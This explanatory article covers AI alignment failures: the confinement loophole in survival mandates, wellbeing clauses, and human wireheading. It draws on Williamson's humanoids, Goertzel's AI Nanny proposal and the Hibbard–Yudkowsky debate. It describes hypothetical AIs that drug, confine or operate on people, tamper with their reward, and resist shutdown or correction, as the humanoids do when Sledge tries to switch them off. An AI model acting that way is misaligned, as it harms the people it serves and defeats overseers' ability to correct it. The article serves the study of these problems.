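# Wellbeing and flourishing clauses in AI survival mandates, and the wireheading loophole

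## Survival mandates, confinement and the kinds of wellbeing clause

A survival mandate, or preservation goal, is an instruction from developers to a powerful AI to keep humanity alive or prevent its extinction. It leaves out almost everything else that people want, so an AI could follow it by moving people into guarded quarters where little can harm them. Satisfying the mandate by restricting people this tightly is called the confinement loophole. The usual repair is to add a wellbeing clause, which requires that people also be happy, satisfied or flourishing. Flourishing here means a life that goes well in several respects at once, such as health, relationships, meaning and character. Whether the clause rules out confinement depends on what it measures and which plans the AI can carry out.

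The loophole is a case of perverse instantiation, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Perverse instantiation*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it as satisfying an AI's goals in ways contrary to its programmers' intentions. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of a chapter in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a very clever AI would know what its makers meant, but its goal would still be the one they actually gave it.

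### Why confinement scores well

Suppose an AI ranks plans by one number, the probability that humanity survives. In a free society people run laboratories, raise armies and build rival machines, and some of these activities carry a small risk of extinction. Restricting them lowers the risk. The goal doesn't include the freedom people lose, so the AI has no reason to stop where a human government would. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) argued more generally that a system optimising a function of n variables, when the objective depends on only k of them, will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. Freedom is one of the remaining variables here. *Edge instantiation*, an article on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, applies Russell's remark to this case and concludes that making people as safe as possible "will drive human freedom to zero".

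The wording of the mandate affects whom the AI would confine. Traffic accidents do not threaten the species, so an AI ordered only to prevent extinction could leave drivers alone and concentrate on laboratories and armies, or keep a reserve population somewhere safe. An AI ordered to keep every person alive would also have to take away people's cars. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes a mild version of that choice. Insurance data for Waymo's self-driving cars show 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers, and some people already ask whether humans have an obligation to stop driving. People debating that question can weigh the enjoyment of driving against the injuries, but a pure survival score includes only the deaths.

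The pressure remains even when the goal is yes-or-no. *Edge instantiation* describes a hypothetical agent that receives a utility of 1 if a cauldron holds at least four buckets of water, and 0 otherwise. The agent can still raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building further agents that keep refilling the cauldron. "Humanity survives" is also either true or false, and some further restriction will nearly always make it slightly more probable.

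All of this presupposes an AI that pursues human survival, which some writers on extinction risk consider a generous assumption. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that executing a criminal takes fewer resources than jailing one, and that an AI that preferred jail would already reflect some success at instilling human values. The page *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats such outcomes as niche scenarios and extinction as overwhelmingly more likely. Developers would therefore face the problem of confinement only after solving the harder problem of getting an AI to pursue human survival at all.

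It is also unclear how far real systems rank plans in this way. In *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein observed that large language models, which learn by imitating human text, did not appear to be maximisers of any kind. They added that reasoning models receive further training that optimises for correct answers, which could bring the older worry back. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that agents built on language models help to resolve reward misspecification. The confinement argument is stronger the harder a system searches for the plan that scores best on a stated goal, and it has little force for a system that mostly imitates people.

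### What a clause can require

People propose wellbeing clauses because survival alone is not enough. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) count permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over its future, as a catastrophe in its own right, even if people stay alive and materially prosperous. A happiness clause only partly addresses this concern, since contented people can still have no influence.

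Adding a wellbeing clause to a survival mandate can also make the result stranger. The Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong told The Telegraph, according to HotHardware's *Oxford Professor Says Future AI Could Enslave Humans*, that the command "keep humans safe and happy" might lead machines to "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". In this example, the machines use the coffins to meet the survival mandate and the heroin to meet the wellbeing clause.

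A wellbeing clause may concern reported wellbeing, which is how well people say or show they are doing, through surveys, ratings or facial expressions. It may instead concern felt wellbeing, which is how good a person's experience feels to them, whatever causes it. A clause can also require that people get what they desire, or that they have the goods on some list.

These options rest on three philosophical theories of what makes a life good for the person who lives it, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. Hedonism holds that wellbeing consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, so a hedonist would write the clause about felt wellbeing. Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are actually fulfilled, not just believed to be. Objective-list accounts hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship or autonomy,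 are good for a person beyond the pleasure they bring. Life satisfaction, which many social scientists favour, may not be a separate option. *Life satisfaction theories*, a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, argues that it is indistinguishable from a desire theory about one's life as a whole.

None of these theories equates wellbeing with what people report about it, but psychologists who study happiness measure it by self-reports and daily questionnaires, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. When engineers implement a clause that its drafters meant to be about pleasure or desire, it may therefore become a clause about reports.

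Designers must also choose the form of the clause. It can set a quantity for the AI to maximise. The AI Safety Book's *Happiness*, a section of an online textbook, says this requires a wellbeing function and describes a model that learned one from human ratings of written scenarios. In a scenario where a runaway train is heading for three people, the model scored pulling a lever to divert the train towards one person at −4.6 and leaving the lever alone at −7.9. The same section describes a clause that sets a minimum level of wellbeing. The AI keeps its ordinary task and its estimate of how good each action is, but the designers subtract a penalty γ from that estimate whenever the action would bring wellbeing below a threshold τ. A clause can also prohibit particular acts, such as drugging people against their will, and give no credit for anything else.

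### Two senses of wireheading

Writers on AI use "wireheading" in two senses. In machine learning it usually means that an agent tampers with its own reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines it as manipulating the apparatus that measures reward instead of pursuing the objective the reward stands for. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that a program converts the state of the world into a number, and an agent that maximises the number may have an incentive to rewrite the program or its output.

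The danger in a wellbeing clause is human wireheading, which means producing good feelings by acting directly on a person's brain instead of improving their life. The textbook section traces the word to early writing about electrodes that stimulate the brain's pleasure centres, and warns that a powerful AI tasked with increasing happiness "might wirehead humanity". Remedies for wireheading in machines do not prevent this. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* recommends architectures in which agents cannot come to control their reward signals. But an AI with a perfectly secure reward signal could still earn a high score by drugging people, because they would feel good and the signal would correctly record it.

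The two senses overlap when the reward comes from human feedback, because the person harmed is also part of how the reward is measured. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) notes that an agent rewarded this way may have an incentive to "hack" the human who supplies the approval, as another agent might hack a sensor.

### A worked ranking

An example with invented numbers shows how the content and form of a clause interact. An AI scores survival in percentage points and wellbeing, W, on a scale from 0 to 10. It ranks plans by survival + wW, where the weight w is the number of percentage points of survival that one point of wellbeing is worth.

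| Plan | Survival | W | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 1 | Total at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free society | 95 | 7 | 98.5 | 102 | 109 |
| Guarded cells | 99.9 | 2 | 100.9 | 101.9 | 103.9 |
| Drugged confinement | 99.9 | 10 | 104.9 | 109.9 | 119.9 |

Without a wellbeing clause, w is 0 and both kinds of confinement score 4.9 points higher than the free society. If the clause is added and drugging is impossible, the free society scores five points more on W than the cells do, so it wins once 5w exceeds 4.9, or w exceeds 0.98. On these assumptions the repair works if someone picks a large enough weight, but that is a demanding condition. *Why ASI Alignment Is Hard*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, notes that people want both happiness and freedom and raises the question of how anyone could specify how much of each is enough.

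If drugging is possible, drugged confinement scores higher than the free society at every positive weight w. Its lead is 4.9 + 3w, so a designer who responds to this bad result by giving wellbeing more weight increases the lead.

A minimum level of W avoids the race for ever higher W but fails for another reason. Suppose the AI must keep W at 5 or above and otherwise maximises survival. This floor excludes the cells but allows both the free society, which scores 95 on survival, and drugged confinement, which scores 99.9, so the AI selects drugged confinement. The same failure can happen without drugs. If the AI furnishes the cells with good food and company, so that they score 99.8 on survival and 6 on W, they pass the floor and beat the free society. The designer can exclude these comfortable cells by raising the floor above 6, but a floor above 7 would exclude the free society too.

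A ban on drugs removes one row from the table, but if the AI can implant electrodes with the same effect, an identical row replaces it. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, another Alignment Forum article, describes a sequence in which each penalty moves the AI to a plan very similar to the one just blocked. Programmers want an AI to make people happy, find it planning to administer heroin, and penalise that. The AI switches to cocaine, then to a new drug that isn't on the banned list, then to paying humans to administer heroin, and then to an advertising campaign for voluntary use.

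### The general condition

The same requirement underlies all these cases. Where confinement is safer than freedom, a clause closes the loophole only if every available confining plan scores worse than some free one on what the clause actually measures. For a weighted sum the arithmetic is short. Let S be a plan's survival score and M its score on the clause. A free plan f outranks a safer confining plan c only if M(f) is greater than M(c), and then only if

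w > (S(c) − S(f)) / (M(f) − M(c)).

For the bare cells this gives 4.9 / 5, or 0.98. For the comfortable cells it gives 4.8 / 1, so the weight must be nearly five times as large. For drugged confinement the denominator is negative, so no positive weight works. A floor meets the condition if it falls between the free plan's score and the scores of all the confining plans. A prohibition meets it if every confining plan breaks the rule and some free plan does not.

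The word "available" is demanding because the set of plans grows with the AI's abilities. *Edge instantiation* describes an agent that can at first please people only in ordinary ways, so everything seems to be working, but later acquires stranger options. The words "actually measures" are also demanding. If M is a survey result, a plan can score 10 by keeping people miserable and falsifying the survey. If M correctly counts autonomy as well as pleasure, drugged confinement might fall to 1, and the free society would then beat it at any weight above about 0.82. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019) judged that several of Bostrom's examples would not satisfy a plural measure of wellbeing, but found that such a measure would not necessarily prevent new perverse instantiations.

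Any M that an AI can compute is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people really want, and Goodhart's law describes what happens to proxies under pressure: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) makes this precise by asking for the average value of the true goal G among outcomes where the proxy M exceeds some level, as that level rises. In the harmless case the average climbs to the best value G can take. In the weak form of the law it stays below some ceiling short of the best, and in the strong form it sinks to the worst. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the outcome depends on how often very large discrepancies between proxy and goal occur, relative to very large values of the goal itself. Where they are common enough, further optimisation does active harm. Drugged confinement is a discrepancy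 of this kind, with a perfect W and a life that hardly anyone would choose. (A strict hedonist would reply that there is no discrepancy, and that the score of 10 is simply correct.)

A clause that fails the condition may still reduce the danger. *Chaining the evil genie*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that constraints can help and imagines the probability of a successful AI takeover falling from 99% to 90% to 80% as designers add them. Real systems are fallible and will not find every plan. How much a patch helps depends on whether similar plans remain available. Banning heroin achieves little if the AI can give people cocaine instead. A measure that gave low marks to anyone's life in a locked room would discourage many plans at once, if engineers could build one that the AI could not fool.

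## Williamson's humanoids and Goertzel's AI Nanny

In Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" (*Astounding Science Fiction*, 1947), robots called humanoids take over a small town to protect its residents. Their Prime Directive, displayed on a sign in their shop window, is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". It doesn't mention happiness, yet the robots operate on people's brains to make them content. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), AI researcher Ben Goertzel seriously proposed building a global guardian. He also left happiness out of its goals, but he included two safeguards that the humanoids lack, one against actions that most people would oppose and one to keep the guardian open to correction.

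Readers of the magazine were already used to helpful robots in 1947. Isaac Asimov had stated his Three Laws of Robotics five years earlier. The first forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm, and the second requires obedience except where it conflicts with the first. Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of “benevolence”*, describes Williamson's story as a look at Asimov's robots from a different angle. (Stoddard was writing for the Libertarian Futurist Society, which honours fiction about freedom and gave the story an award in 2018.)

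### From a free trial to brain surgery

The takeover begins in the humanoids' shop, where one of them offers Underhill, a seller of clumsy household androids, a free trial at his home. It tells him that humanoids have already eliminated unhappiness on many other planets. The next morning another humanoid brings a form to his office that would sign his property over to the Humanoid Institute in exchange for its service. He answers that he would rather run his own business and take care of himself, and the humanoid replies that this is impossible under the Prime Directive. It doesn't make him sign, but it expects the free demonstrations to make most people glad to do so, and it points out that he won't sell many more androids.

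Underhill's business collapses the same day through ordinary commerce. A salesman quits because his new humanoid says he no longer needs to work. A customer wants a refund for an android she bought the week before. The bank, where the humanoids have made a large deposit, refuses Underhill another loan and threatens bankruptcy proceedings. The trucking company that delivers his stock has already signed itself over to the humanoids.

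The robots then restrict movement. When Underhill, upset, drives into cross traffic, a humanoid stops him and explains that it is helping the police for the time being. It says that driving is "much too dangerous for human beings" and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. It adds that the town won't need police once every human being is "completely supervised".

The humanoids also supervise people at home. *Perfect Servants* (Stoddard, 2006) recounts that they won't let Underhill's wife cook, because kitchens contain sharp tools and hot surfaces. They forbid her to read novels, because novels are about unhappy people in dangerous situations. They also don't allow anyone to choose to die.

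Underhill's lodger, an old man named Sledge, turns out to be the inventor of the humanoids. He built them after one of his discoveries led to a war that ruined his planet. He designed them to prevent any human from misusing them, so nobody can simply order them to stop. According to Writing Atlas' *With Folded Hands*, a summary of the plot, Sledge and Underhill build a device to switch off the Prime Directive from a distance, but it doesn't work. The humanoids make Sledge accept medical care, then say that a brain tumour had caused him to rebel and to believe he was their creator. Sledge no longer remembers his earlier life and says he is happy. Underhill gives in and accepts their service, silently lamenting that he cannot escape.

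### How "harm" comes to include unhappiness

If harm means bodily injury, the directive is a survival mandate for individuals, and it already leads to confinement, since cars and kitchen knives can injure people. The ban on sad novels makes sense only if the robots also count distress as harm. The humanoid in Underhill's office confirms this wider reading when it says, "We exist only to increase the happiness and safety of mankind." An AI that interprets "harm" broadly can therefore act on a wellbeing clause even if nobody wrote one.

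Sledge recalls that the humanoids' supervision made people on his own planet miserable. On the wider reading, that misery is a harm the robots must relieve. They could do so by giving people back their cars and kitchens, but that would bring back the injuries. Surgery relieves the misery and keeps people safe, so it outranks freedom for the same reason that drugged confinement did in the worked ranking above.

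The humanoids have a rule that might have protected Sledge. One of them tells Underhill that they cannot injure a human being "unless to prevent greater injury to another". They get round this by attributing Sledge's dissent to a tumour, since removing a tumour counts as treatment.

Robots that cared only about bodily safety might also have operated on Sledge, because he has just attacked the humanoids and, as Stoddard points out, they must preserve themselves to guard anyone. But Stoddard says the humanoids generally operate on people who find their protection frustrating. Most of those people have no weapon that could reach the robots' home planet, so the happiness reading explains these cases better.

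The order to "obey" does little to stop any of this. When Underhill shouts at the humanoid in his office to get out, it puts the form on his desk and leaves. It accepts small orders like that one, but not his decision to look after himself. Asimov explicitly ranked protection above obedience, whereas Williamson's directive lists the two without ranking them, and the humanoids put protection first. Stoddard compares the humanoids with the Machines in Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict", which plan the world economy and deal with executives who oppose them by making small errors that lose those executives money and influence. This is a milder result of the same priority, since people who oppose the humanoids lose their memories.

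A survey of the town at the end of the story would count both Sledge and Underhill as satisfied. Sledge means what he says, but Underhill is wretched, even though he has accepted the humanoids' service. A clause about reported wellbeing would therefore be met for both men. One about felt wellbeing would be met only for Sledge, so it would give the robots a reason to operate on Underhill as well. Measuring what people feel instead of what they report is usually better, but here it would leave Underhill unable to disagree even privately.

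The story is valuable for the order of its events. Each step is a plausible reading of the same nine words, and many customers welcome the early steps. The story is not evidence that real machines would behave this way, because Williamson invented the humanoids and chose how they read their rule. He later traced the story's mood to his early childhood on an isolated ranch, where his mother kept him in a crib too long because she feared for his safety.

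### Why Goertzel proposed a Nanny

Goertzel had found a happiness goal inadequate some years before he described the Nanny. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004), he warned that maximising happiness might produce a "universal orgasm", a universe of constant joy in which minds and human life no longer exist. He therefore added growth, meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. This wasn't enough to protect people either because, as he noted, humans are far from maximally happy and an AI could do better by replacing them. So he added choice, the principle that beings should be allowed to choose unhappiness or stagnation.

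In this scheme, the AI has to weigh choice against happiness and growth. When two beings want incompatible things, the AI should side with the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth overall. A humanoid could use this rule against Sledge, whose wish to switch the robots off conflicts with the wishes of everyone who enjoys their service.

In the same essay, Goertzel described an alternative he called "AI Big Brother", an AI dictator with stability as a main goal, which would keep the peace and prevent anyone from building dangerous technology. He tentatively preferred the scheme based on happiness, growth and choice. By 2011 he had moved, "gradually and reluctantly", towards the idea of a temporary guardian. It would be somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps by as much as people exceed apes. It would have access to surveillance systems around the world, control a large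 force of robots, and be connected to self-driving cars and home automation systems.

Goertzel rested the case on five premises:

- Nobody can practicably halt the exponential advance of technology.
- As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
- Humans become less and less able to monitor what others are developing and to prevent disasters.
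- A Nanny would be significantly easier to build than an AI that could be relied on to bring about a good Singularity, the point at which machines drive technological change too fast for people to follow.
- A permanent or very long halt to new technology would be undesirable.

Goertzel described the last premise as a value judgement and the other four as likely but uncertain. The last premise also explains the name, since a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. The following year, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* also considered a Nanny that would prevent the Singularity for ever.

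### The seven goals

The Nanny would choose whichever actions it calculates will best achieve its preprogrammed goals. In the 2011 article Goertzel listed seven:

1. a strong inhibition against modifying these preprogrammed goals
2. a strong inhibition against rapidly modifying its own general intelligence
3. a mandate to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
4. a mandate to help abolish human disease, involuntary human death and the practical scarcity of commonly useful resources, such as food, water, housing and computers
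5. a mandate to prevent the development of any technology that would threaten its work on the other goals
6. a strong inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose, if they knew about the action beforehand
7. a mandate to be open-minded when intelligent, thoughtful humans suggest that it may be misinterpreting its original goals.

Goertzel presented the list as a rough sketch, and a real design could add to it or replace parts of it. The list has no clause about wellbeing or liberty, so whether the Nanny would lock people up or drug them depends on what the seven goals imply together.

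The mandate on disease, death and scarcity does not rule out confinement. People in guarded quarters can have food, housing, computers and excellent medical care, and they die in fewer accidents. The word "involuntary" makes this mandate looser than the humanoids' directive, because the Nanny would have no duty to stop a person who has decided to die. It would still have a reason to stop a mountaineer, who accepts a risk of death without wanting to die.

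The same mandate does not directly mention drugged contentment, but the meaning of "disease" could expand as the meaning of "harm" does in Williamson's story. Depression is a disease, and doctors already treat some patients by stimulating their brains. If the Nanny classified resentment of its rule as a disorder, the mandate would give it a reason to treat people who resent it.

The mandate to prevent threatening technologies gives the Nanny a stronger reason to confine people. The Nanny could make rival technologies less likely by restricting the people who might invent them, beginning with AI researchers and biologists. Keeping them blissful with drugs would work as well as locking them up, since they would be unlikely to build a competitor in that state. A reader who commented below Goertzel's article saw this possibility. One version of the reader's alternative to the Nanny was to wirehead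 people into passivity and provide food and shelter, to keep them out of the way while others prepared the Singularity, but the reader preferred a gentler version.

The 200-year limit restricts how long the Nanny rules but not how it treats people in the meantime. It also requires only that the successor be more intelligent, not that it be kinder. Goertzel wanted the delay so that people could learn how to create a good Singularity, which they could hardly do while imprisoned or drugged. But the list doesn't include this purpose, so the Nanny could meet the deadline by designing the successor itself.

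The two inhibitions on self-modification address other dangers. If the Nanny's intelligence stays roughly fixed, it will acquire fewer strange new plans over time, which makes its behaviour easier to predict from early tests. The limit is loose, though. Goertzel compares the gap between the Nanny and humans to the gap between humans and apes, which is wide enough for humans to keep apes in enclosures. An AI might also get round such an inhibition by building a separate, more capable system instead of modifying itself. The inhibition against changing its goals would stop the Nanny from drifting into tyranny, but it would also preserve any mistake its programmers made in setting those goals.

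### What the majority clause blocks

Of the seven goals, the inhibition against actions that a strong majority would oppose protects people the most. Most people would presumably object to a plan to lock up all of humanity or to drug everyone into bliss. Keeping the plan secret wouldn't help the Nanny, because the test is what people would think if they knew. Approval after the event wouldn't help either. Sledge's contentment wouldn't count, because the relevant opinion is the one people would have held before the surgery.

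The figures used earlier show why this differs from a happiness term. Confinement had a survival score of 99.9 and the free society 95. Suppose that the Nanny ranks plans by survival and subtracts a penalty, P, from any plan that a strong majority would oppose in advance. The free society then wins whenever

P > 99.9 − 95 = 4.9.

The condition is the same whether or not the confined people are drugged, because they would oppose both plans beforehand. Increasing P therefore makes both kinds of confinement less attractive, whereas giving more weight to happiness did not.

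But the penalty P works only if it is large enough, and Goertzel called for a "strong inhibition", which is weaker than a prohibition. If the Nanny judged that the danger from free people had grown, the gap between the survival scores would widen, and P might no longer be large enough.

The clause also gives little protection to minorities. Goertzel didn't say how large a strong majority is. If it means two thirds, then in a world of eight billion people the Nanny could confine a hundred thousand AI researchers unless more than five billion people objected. Much of the pressure towards confinement falls on small groups like this, since relatively few people can build dangerous technology.

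A sequence of small steps could also get past the clause if the Nanny considers each action separately. In Two Rivers most people would have accepted the free trial, some would have welcomed humanoid drivers, and the humanoids expected most people to sign the form gladly. If the humanoids had described complete supervision at the beginning, a strong majority might well have opposed it. The clause would then have stopped them, provided that the "result" of an action includes what it eventually leads to. The final surgery affects one man, and neighbours who heard only that the doctors were removing a tumour would have no reason to object. The clause therefore needs a rule about how fully and honestly the Nanny must describe an action when it predicts people's reactions. A guardian that could change opinions in advance would also face less opposition.

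Even if the clause works perfectly, it is only a veto. A majority can use it to block an action but not to order one, so people could not use it to make the Nanny shut down. It also doesn't apply to the Nanny's installation, which happens before the clause is in force. Goertzel accepted that a Nanny could come about either through closer cooperation between the most powerful governments or through some party creating and installing one without everyone's permission.

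A strong majority would be less likely to object to voluntary drugging than to any kind of force, and might not object at all if the Nanny merely offered everyone a harmless and extremely pleasant drug. The list doesn't require this offer because the Nanny has no happiness goal, which is a real advantage over the humanoids. But the Nanny's mandate to prevent rival technologies would be easier to fulfil if many inventors accepted the drug.

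### Listening to objections

The mandate to be open-minded is meant to catch mistakes that the other goals miss. A prisoner could tell the Nanny that ending involuntary death was never supposed to mean this, and the Nanny would have to consider the point but not agree with it. The Nanny would also decide for itself which humans count as intelligent and thoughtful, and it might exclude a critic it regards as ill.

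The mandate is even weaker against drugged contentment, because it relies on somebody objecting. People who feel wonderful have little reason to complain, so the Nanny would hear least about the mistake that most needed correcting, and it might interpret their silence as a sign that it had understood its goals correctly.

Goertzel conceded much of this. He called specifying the goals precisely a tough problem without a perfect solution, and he allowed that the Nanny might misinterpret the mandate to be open-minded too. He wanted people to gain experience with such a system before giving it much power. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) thought it unlikely that anyone would find a way to ensure that advanced AI is friendly to humans, though they denied that the only alternatives were throttling its development and plunging ahead recklessly.

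This difficulty bears on the premise that a Nanny would be easier to build than an AI that could safely launch a Singularity. Goertzel found it wholly implausible that the Nanny could be the harder project, since an AI that keeps rewriting itself must preserve its goals through changes that nobody can foresee. His argument is persuasive about keeping goals stable, a problem the Nanny largely avoids. But the Nanny avoids little of the problem of choosing the right goals. It would still need goals precise enough to make it stop every dangerous rival without harming the people it guards, and it is not clear that writing them is any easier for a guardian of limited intelligence than for a more powerful AI.

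Goertzel also rejected the objection that such an AI would come to want power for itself. He argued that power corrupts people because of human psychology, and that an AI built to pursue certain goals has no automatic tendency to replace them with selfish ones. Even if he is right, an unselfish AI could still confine people. The humanoids never become selfish, but they take over Two Rivers while pursuing the goal that Sledge gave them.

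Goertzel admitted that the AI Nanny was an odious idea and that he disliked it himself, but he thought government was odious too, and necessary for similar reasons. He invited critics to propose something less odious that was still moderately realistic. That is a fair demand if the alternative is a serious risk of extinction, and people would then be justified in accepting a good deal of supervision. The demand is harder to apply to a guardian that resists changes to its own goals, because people would have to compare it with the alternatives before they had lived under it. Goertzel answered only "Oops" to an imagined critic who asked what would happen if somebody discovered a fatal flaw shortly after the Nanny was switched on, when it was too late to undo.

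## The smiling faces and the dopamine drip

Goertzel left happiness out of his guardian's goals. Ten years earlier, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had proposed superintelligent machines whose main value would be human happiness. His proposal began a long argument about what a powerful AI would do if its makers told it to make people happy. The participants first disagreed about whether the AI would recognise happiness correctly, and later about whether an AI that understood its makers' intentions would act on them.

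### Hibbard's proposal

Hibbard (2001) argued in *Super-intelligent machines* that laws like Asimov's are always ambiguous, and he worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes" in them. He therefore wanted to give machines values instead. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then wire the trained recogniser permanently into a more intelligent machine. This machine would learn by reinforcement, repeating behaviour that earns a reward, in this case people's happiness, and dropping behaviour that earns a penalty, their unhappiness. It would also learn to predict how happy people will be in future, and those predictions would count towards the reward.

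Hibbard saw some of the dangers, including that a machine maximising average happiness might earn a reward by causing the deaths of unhappy people. He therefore advised against reducing its values to a single number. His model was a mother's love, which values each child and puts energy where the children need it. He also wanted the machine to have no interests of its own. But the reward came from expressions of happiness, so his proposal was a clause about reported wellbeing.

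Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), attacked the plan on a mailing list in 2003. He said that an AI could satisfy the recogniser with a drug, which he called "euphoride", or with quintillions of tiny mechanical mannequins, and that it would appear to work until it had the physical power to replace people. Hibbard (2003) quoted the attack and answered it in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*.

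Hibbard replied that this described a reflex, not intelligence. An intelligent machine, he said, predicts the long-term effects of its actions, which requires a model of the world. In that model, happiness would be associated with family life, friends, freedom and enough food, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He compared the machine to a baby that at first values only touch, warmth and milk but grows to value its mother in a much richer way. He added that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, and that it never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

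The comparison explains how simple rewards can grow into rich values in people, but it doesn't show that every learning system develops the same way. A model that links addiction to unhappiness would also give the AI no reason to avoid a new drug that makes people happy without harming them.

A survival mandate would rule out the mannequins, because they replace people, but not the drug, which keeps people alive. The wellbeing clause would have to rule out the drug.

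### Would the AI mistake a smiley face for a smile?

In a draft book chapter that he circulated in 2006, Yudkowsky replaced the mannequins with a simpler example. He imagined a neural network trained to tell smiling faces from frowning ones, and asked whether a superintelligence built around it would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) quotes the published version, in which the AI seems to work well during development and fails only after it becomes smarter than its programmers.

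Hibbard objected that Yudkowsky had assumed a poor version of his idea. *Re: Two draft papers* (Hibbard, 2006) argues that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser that reads faces better than people do and would not be fooled by molecular smiley faces. *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) adds that Yudkowsky's scenario needs an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny picture from a human face.

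Hibbard had also given up the idea of a fixed recogniser by then. In a 2004 paper he had proposed that the machine keep learning what people and their happiness look like, with people's agreement as the reward for learning correctly. In another email, he asked Yudkowsky to attack a strong version of the plan, in which the AI treats death as the greatest possible unhappiness, gives unhappiness more weight than happiness, and models what makes each person happy in the long term.

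Yudkowsky (2006), in the same thread, agreed that a superintelligence could easily tell a smiley face from a smiling person, but said that telling them apart is different from putting them in different categories. Two photographs of the same smiling person are also easy to tell apart, and Hibbard would want the machine to count both as smiles.

*Magical Categories* illustrates the danger with a story that Yudkowsky said might not be true. Army researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then classified another 100 photographs without a mistake, but it did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

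Yudkowsky supported the story by counting possible concepts. A black-and-white image 256 pixels wide and 256 high has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept such as "smile" divides these images into those that fit and those that don't, so the number of possible concepts is 2 raised to the number of images. With only four pixels, there are 16 possible images and 2^16, or 65,536, possible concepts. If trainers label ten of the images, 2^6, or 64, concepts still fit every label. They differ only in how they classify the six unlabelled images. A molecular smiley face is like one of those six, since nobody includes it in the training data.

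How the AI treats new cases therefore depends on how it generalises, which the labels alone don't determine. Yudkowsky thought people find the right answer obvious because they use their own values to reach it. They reject the molecular smiley because they know what they want the machine to do, though the same people might say that the painted Mona Lisa is smiling.

New technology also creates cases that nobody considered when labelling earlier examples. Yudkowsky's example was Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support was the subject of a long dispute. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach an AI whether switching off her life support would be murder. Similarly, examples of happy people today may not teach an AI whether somebody whose brain it has rebuilt is happy.

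Hibbard answered part of this well by pointing out that people also learn concepts from a limited number of examples and mostly agree about new ones. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as people do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them, and almost everyone agrees that a molecular smiley face is not a human being. In the email Hibbard was answering, Yudkowsky had already noted that a machine with this kind of reward must also classify what counts as agreement, and that it might accept molecular speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!"

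Yudkowsky had another objection, which applies even if the AI's concept of a smile matches Hibbard's exactly. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it has advanced technology, it can fix people's faces in permanent smiles and then copy the faces.

Hibbard eventually conceded something similar. By 2008 he wanted the AI to value people's long-term life satisfaction, which is much harder to fake than a smile. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he acknowledged that such an AI would maximise its reward by modifying humans to be easier to satisfy. He still thought the smiley-face argument was wrong, but he now called it moot. The error he admitted is more serious for a wellbeing clause, because it doesn't depend on the AI misunderstanding satisfaction. The modified people really would be satisfied, and an accurate measure would score them highly.

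### Bostrom's repairs

Bostrom considered several ways of wording such a goal in *Superintelligence* (2014). The philosopher John Danaher's summary for IEET, a think tank on the ethics of new technology, begins with the goal of making people smile. Programmers who chose this goal would probably imagine an AI that tells good jokes. But jokes take work and sometimes fail, and the AI could produce smiles more reliably by paralysing everyone's facial muscles in a broad smile.

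Suppose the programmers add that the AI must not interfere directly with facial muscles. This rules out paralyzing them, but the AI can still stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. The amended goal is also no closer to happiness than the original, because a person can be miserable with either kind of smile.

Changing the goal to "make us happy" is a better fix because it targets happiness itself instead of an outward sign of it. A fixed grin on a miserable person no longer counts. But the AI could meet this goal by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains and keeping them in a permanent "bliss loop". If happiness means pleasure, these people are happy, and measuring their happiness more accurately would confirm it.

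The programmers could then forbid direct interference with the brain. That would rule out the electrodes, but it might still allow a drug in the water supply. They would also need to define "direct", since music and conversation change people's brains too. A definition broad enough to cover every drug would probably also cover coffee and antidepressants.

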